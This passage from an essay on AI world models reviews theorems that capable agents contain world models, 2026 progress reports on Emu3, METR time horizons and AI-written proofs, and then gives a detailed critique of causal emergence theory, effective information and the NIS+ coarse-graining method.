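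*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to find out whether the agent knows this. We offer it a choice between two goals for 100 presses: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. As we raise k, it switches from the second goal to the first at around k = 70, which reveals the probability. We can recover the whole transition rule by repeating the procedure for other states and actions. The possible error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in the goal. The method doesn't work on an agent that only looks one step ahead, because such an agent doesn't need to know the transition rule.

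These theorems support the third premise of the view associated with Zhang, that general intelligence needs a model of what actions do, but not LeCun's further claim that engineers have to design that model in. The proofs treat the agent as a black box, so they apply equally to an agent with a separate world-model module and to a language model whose world model is spread across its parameters. If scaling produced a sufficiently capable agent, the theorems imply that it would also have produced a world model.

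They also don't establish whether any existing system is capable enough. The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can observe all of it, and that the agent is competent at a wide range of goals. Real offices and kitchens are messier, and a model that succeeds at many tasks may still fail at the ones that would reveal a gap in its knowledge.

### The record up to December 2026

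In early 2026, *Nature* published a paper on Emu3 in which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) argued for pure prediction. Emu3 is a model that turns text, images and video into tokens and learns to predict the next one. It performed about as well as specialised systems at describing and generating pictures. A version that also predicted robot actions matched purpose-built models on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm must follow several instructions in a row.

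LeCun said in his 2024 slides that generative prediction only works for text and other discrete data. Emu3 makes images discrete so that generative prediction can work on them too. Huang argued in an interview, Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, that next-token prediction is the path to general intelligence and that only the supply of language data has reached a limit. He thinks scaling can continue with data from scientific experiments.

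Huang's colleague Wang Zhongyuan, the institute's president, is less convinced that predicting tokens is enough. He told ifeng Tech in June 2026 that a world model has to predict the next physical state and learn through interaction. He said a video generator can show pigs flying, and a robot that relied on one might think it could fly too. Wang doesn't accept JEPA as the answer either, because a prediction about visual representations need not follow the laws of physics. Physis-v0.1 is BAAI's attempt to combine the language and visual approaches. Wang calls it very early work and compares the field today to deep learning in 2012.

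Progress on software and mathematics has been much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model were equally likely to make an error that made it fail at any point in a task, a horizon 27 times as long would mean an hourly rate of such errors one twenty-seventh as high. This is only a rough estimate because METR tested the newer models on new, harder tasks.

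AI systems have also solved major open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

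This refutes the argument from compounding errors as a limit on what such systems can do. The language models behind these agents still write one token after another. If each token had an independent 1% chance of containing an uncorrectable error, a 10,000-token proof would have about a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of being correct. Evidently the models make far fewer errors than that, or they and their proof checkers catch the errors, and probably both are true.

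It is much weaker evidence that next-token prediction is enough on its own. Othello-GPT and the taxi models had no other training. The systems that METR tested and those that found the proofs were also trained with reinforcement learning, and they use tools and search through many attempts. Reinforcement learning and tools let a model act and see the result, which training on prediction alone does not. To find out how much of the progress came from prediction, someone would have to train a model of the same size on prediction alone and give it the same tests.

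Still, the developers have not said that they needed anything like LeCun's separate world model. Language models and world models are also less distinct than he suggests. Text often records an action and its result, such as a command and the computer's output. A model that learns to predict the output from the command is learning a transition rule for that computer, even if nobody designed it to.

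LeCun's argument is strongest for the physical world. In 2023 he pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher in minutes, while no robot could do it. A robot has to drop a real plate to learn that it breaks, whereas a proof checker can test an idea in seconds. Wang said in June 2026 that robot models still only carry out tasks passively in a single setting, and that it may take three to five years to collect enough data.

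## Multiscale representation: Zhang's research on causal emergence

A world model also needs a suitable level of detail. The hospital robot planned in terms of corridors and minutes because a plan made of wheel rotations would have been far too long. In his research on causal emergence, Zhang looks for a principled way to choose this level.

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory of causal emergence in 2013. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, explains the idea with a thermostat. Someone who knew the position of every particle in a room could predict that the thermostat would read 20°C, but countless other arrangements would have given the same reading, because the reading depends on the temperature. A large-scale description can therefore express a causal relationship better than a detailed one, even though the details determine everything at the large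 scale.

### Effective information

The theory measures the strength of a system's causal relationships by its effective information (EI). Suppose a system has N states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A researcher sets the present state uniformly at random, lets the system take one step, and asks how many bits the next state reveals about the present one:

EI = I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁) = H(Xₜ₊₁) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ), with Xₜ uniform.

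H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice among N equally likely options has an entropy of log₂ N. For a system with N states, EI reaches its maximum, also log₂ N, when every state leads with certainty to a different next state. It falls if the next state is random or if many states lead to the same one. Causal emergence occurs when a coarse-grained description has a higher EI than the detailed one.

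Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, give an example with four states. The first three move at random among themselves, and the fourth stays put. If the researcher picks the present state uniformly, all four next states are equally likely, so H(Xₜ₊₁) is 2 bits. Three times in four, the next state is a random choice among three, which has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. So

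EI = 2 − 0.75 · log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can merge the first three states into one, A, and call the fourth B. Each of these two states always leads back to itself, so EI is 1 bit, about 0.19 bits more than with four states.

The gain comes entirely from a change in the intervention. The researcher starts the system in one of the first three states three-quarters of the time in the four-state description, but in A only half the time in the two-state description. If the system still started in A three-quarters of the time, the result would again be 0.81 bits. In general, merging states can't add information about a given set of trials, so any gain in bits has to come from changing the starting probabilities.

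The gain also depends on the sizes of the groups. Hoel considers eight states in two groups of four, where each state moves at random within its own group. Merging each group into one state gives the obvious large-scale description, but EI is 1 bit before and after, so there is no causal emergence under the 2013 theory.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the uniform distribution is extraneous to the system. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, give the usual defence, that using observed frequencies would defeat the purpose of intervening. If a light switch is nearly always on, its record is little help in learning what it does, so an experimenter would try both positions. Hoel adds that each scale needs its own distribution, because otherwise we'd have to weight each position of the switch by the number of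 atomic arrangements that produce it. This is a good reason to test each scale with its own distribution, but comparing EI across scales then means comparing the results of two different experiments, so a higher EI at the large scale doesn't show that merging states revealed anything new.

### How NIS and NIS+ learn a coarse-graining

To use the 2013 theory, a researcher needs to know the transition probabilities and then find the best way to group the states. There are 115,975 ways to group ten states and about 50 trillion ways to group twenty. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, used neural networks to learn both the grouping and the dynamics from data. Suppose the data describe a system with p numbers at each moment, and we want a summary of q numbers. NIS works as follows:

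1. Encode. An invertible network turns the p numbers into p new ones. The step is reversible, so it loses nothing.
2. Discard. NIS keeps the first q numbers and drops the rest. All the loss of information happens here, so the researcher controls how much the model can keep.
3. Predict. A second network predicts the next values of the q numbers.
4. Decode. NIS fills the empty places with random noise and runs the encoder backwards to predict the next detailed state.

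Training reduces the error of the final prediction, which forces the encoder to put the information that matters for prediction into the first q numbers. Zhang and Liu repeat the training for different values of q and choose the value with the highest EI per dimension. They divide by the number of dimensions because total EI tends to grow with that number.

In NIS, EI only ranks models that have already learned to predict. NIS+, which Yang and colleagues developed, also raises EI during training. If y is the summary and x̂ the predicted detailed state, NIS+ minimises

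Σₜ w(xₜ) ‖yₜ − g(yₜ₊₁)‖ + λ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁‖.

The second term is the prediction error, and λ sets its importance. The first term uses a reverse predictor, g, which predicts the present summary from the next one. This works because EI also equals H(Yₜ) − H(Yₜ | Yₜ₊₁). The uniform intervention fixes H(Yₜ), so EI rises as the present state becomes easier to recover from the next. The weight w imitates the intervention. If one summary state is ten times as common as another, each example of it counts a tenth as much. NIS+ uses g only during training, to improve the encoder.

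Reweighting can make rare states count for more, but it can't add states that are missing from the data. If NIS+ does well on the missing states, the network must have extrapolated correctly.

### Tests on data unlike the training set

Yang and colleagues first tested NIS+ on a standard epidemic model, which tracks the shares of a population that are healthy and infected. They made two noisy copies of each share, so the detailed state had four numbers while the true dynamics had two. They compared NIS+ with NIS, with an ordinary feed-forward network, and with a variational autoencoder (another kind of network that compresses its input). All four models had roughly the same number of parameters and had to predict ten steps ahead.

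For the hardest test, Yang and colleagues removed from the training data every state in which a third or less of the population was healthy, then tested the models on the full range. NIS+ had the smallest errors with both the full and the reduced training data, and the models' errors differed more with the reduced data.

The comparison with NIS is the most informative because NIS has the same design without the training for EI. This comparison suggests that raising EI helped. Yang and colleagues also added the reweighting and the reverse predictor to the feed-forward network and the autoencoder, but both still did worse than NIS+. They concluded that the invertible encoder was necessary too.

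The second system was a flock of 16 simulated birds in two groups that turned at different angles. Their positions and velocities were described by 64 numbers, and causal emergence was highest when the network summarized these in eight. Four of the eight depended mainly on one group and four on the other, although the network was given no information about the groups. In training, all the birds started inside a circle. When they started on larger circles, the errors of both NIS and NIS+ grew, but NIS+ had smaller errors at every radius.

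Measurement noise increased causal emergence, up to the point where the predictions became unreliable, while randomness in the birds' own turns reduced it. This makes sense because a summary can average out measurement errors, but random turns break up the flock it summarizes.

These results matter for AI because neural networks often fail on data unlike their training data. However, the tests changed only the starting states, not the infection rate or the rules the birds follow, so they don't show that NIS+ works when the causal mechanism changes.

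The third test used brain scans of 830 people who watched the same film clip. Yang and colleagues reduced each scan to 100 numbers, trained NIS+ on 800 people and tested it on the other 30. Causal emergence was highest when NIS+ summarised the whole brain in a single number, and that number depended mostly on visual areas. But with 27 numbers, errors grew more slowly as the model predicted further ahead, even though causal emergence was negative. Yang and colleagues suggest that the 27-number model overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its training data. That is hard to accept, because overfitting normally makes predictions worse for people outside the training data, and the model was tested on such people. A simpler explanation is that the scale with the highest EI was not the best scale for long-range prediction.

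### What a coarse-graining can hide

Eberhardt and Lee also object that Hoel's large-scale variables make interventions ambiguous. Suppose state 3 in the four-state example has a 5% chance of moving to state 4, from which there is no return. Merging the first three states into A still raises EI, from 0.76 to 0.94 bits. The two-state model gives A a 1.7% chance of moving to B, but the real chance is 5% from state 3 and zero from states 1 and 2. So the effect of putting the system in A depends on which of the three states we choose.

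Their other objection is that the order of operations matters. If the system starts in state 3, running it for one step and then merging the states gives a 5% chance of B. Merging the states first and then running the two-state model gives 1.7%. If state 4 is a disaster, the merged model badly understates the danger of being in state 3.

Yang and colleagues answer that NIS+ must also predict the detailed states within a set error. This rules out many bad coarse-grainings, because a summary that merges very different states usually predicts badly. But in practice they apply the limit to the average error, which may hardly change if the model predicts a rare danger badly. Liu and Zhang (2026) acknowledge in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that predicting the details accurately is only one requirement, and that the large-scale dynamics must also match the result of running the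 detailed system and then summarising it.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, raises a more philosophical objection. Any intervention on a large-scale state is also an intervention on the details beneath it, so a higher EI shows only that the large-scale description is more informative, not that the large scale has causal powers of its own. This seems right, but it barely weakens the case for multiscale AI, because an agent that has to plan needs a useful description whether or not the large scale has any extra causal power.

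### Hoel's revision and Zhang's singular values

In his 2025 version, Hoel accepts that EI misses some cases and that the original theory wrongly settled on a single best scale. He replaces EI with a score based on how reliably causes produce their effects and how specific those effects are to their causes. One version of the score equals EI divided by log₂ N, and in the original four-state example it rises from 0.41 to 1. If A keeps three-quarters of the probability, it still rises to 0.81, so the gain no longer depends on resetting the intervention. Hoel also discards coarse-grainings whose dynamics are inconsistent with the detailed system, and credits each remaining scale with what it adds.

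This is an improvement, but it changes what the theory measures. With A at three-quarters, the two-state description carries the same 0.81 bits as the four-state one. Its score is higher because it can carry at most 1 bit, while the four-state one can carry 2. A description therefore scores higher if it carries the same information with fewer states. Compression accounts for the whole gain in this example, although Hoel thinks causal emergence is more than compression.

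Zhang and colleagues took another route in 2024 and tried to measure causal emergence without choosing a coarse-graining at all. They put the transition probabilities in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix transmits each of its independent patterns. In the original example, these are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The zeros appear because the first three states have identical transition probabilities, so two of the three rows are redundant. If r of the N singular values σᵢ are above zero, the degree of causal emergence is

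ΔΓ = (1/r − 1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ.

Here that is (1/2 − 1/4) × 2 = 0.5. In noisy systems the small values are rarely exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues say this avoids the problems that Eberhardt and Lee found, because the measure involves no coarse-graining. That is true of the measure, but anyone who wants a simpler model still has to choose which states to merge. In the version with the 5% risk, two singular values are still exactly zero, because the row for state 3 is a mixture of the rows for states 1 and 4. The measure therefore still indicates causal emergence and does not reveal the problem with state 3.

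They also acknowledge that the matrix is hard to estimate from data and grows exponentially with the number of variables. A system of 100 on-off switches has about 10³⁰ states. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025) extends the approach to continuous systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, which can be described without listing every state.

Another weakness they list is that the measure doesn't capture how a whole can be more than its parts. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) addresses this by separating what each variable contributes alone from what several contribute only together. For example, if two switches control one lamp, we may learn nothing about the lamp from the position of either switch until we know the position of the other.

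Zhang's position on whether emergence is objective seems to have changed. Yang and colleagues called NIS+ an objective observer, and the 2024 paper called its measure an intrinsic property of the dynamics. In November 2026, Liu and Zhang wrote that emergence depends on both the coarse-graining and the property one wants to improve, and that no view of a system is best regardless of these choices. The later position is more convincing, because whether to merge state 3 with the other states depends on whether one wants to avoid ending up in state 4.

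### Choosing a scale for an agent

In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that we can regard the large-scale dynamics as an intelligent agent's internal model. The agent must then balance the information it loses by coarse-graining against the gain in reversibility, meaning how well it can infer the previous state from the present one. This is better support than Zhang's 2021 lecture, which was about scientists, for the fourth premise of the view associated with him, that a world model must work at several scales. But it is a suggestion at the end of a mathematical paper, and none of the experiments includes an agent.

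In LeCun's hierarchy, higher levels drop detail so that they can predict further ahead. For example, the plan for the Beijing trip can include the flight weeks in advance, but not the position of the taxi outside the door. Zhang's methods instead favour the scale at which the current and next states best determine each other.

Suppose a heating system brings a room to 20°C within an hour, whatever the temperature was before. A model that predicts an hour ahead will always be right, so LeCun's criterion favours keeping this description. But if each step lasts an hour, the description's EI is zero, because the initial temperature can't be inferred from the final one. Such a process is very useful to a planner, because it produces the right result without anyone having to check the starting conditions. EI alone is therefore a poor criterion for an agent. NIS+ avoids part of the problem because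 it also has to predict well. Its reweighting also makes it less likely to neglect rare situations.

The two approaches also differ in how many scales they keep. LeCun's agent would use several at once. NIS+ can train models at several scales together, but Yang and colleagues do this to find the best scale. Hoel's revised theory is closer to the fourth premise on this point, because it allows several scales to matter in the same system.

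### From small systems to large models

In the NIS+ experiments, the detailed states had 4 numbers for the epidemic, 64 for the birds and 100 for the brain scans. Each network learned one system, and none chose actions or used language. A generally intelligent system would have to find useful scales in situations it had never seen and switch between those scales as its goals changed. Yang and colleagues propose extending their method to language understanding and image classification, but their results don't show that it would work there.

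Recent work on large models has taken up related ideas. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) criticises most research on emergence in language models for ignoring coarse-grained theories, which predict a system's behaviour from a few large-scale variables. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) proposes such a theory for language models, in which researchers measure large-scale states from a model's internal activity. This could help people predict and control a model, but it describes the model and is not evidence that the model itself represents the world at several scales.

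*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) uses EI directly and proves that it is higher at the large scale under certain assumptions, including conditions in which a single deterministic mechanism dominates. We would need measurements to know whether real language models meet those conditions. No known experiment has trained a large language model to raise EI and then checked whether it reasons or handles unfamiliar problems better. The closest evidence so far is the comparison between NIS+ and NIS on the epidemic model and the 16 simulated birds.
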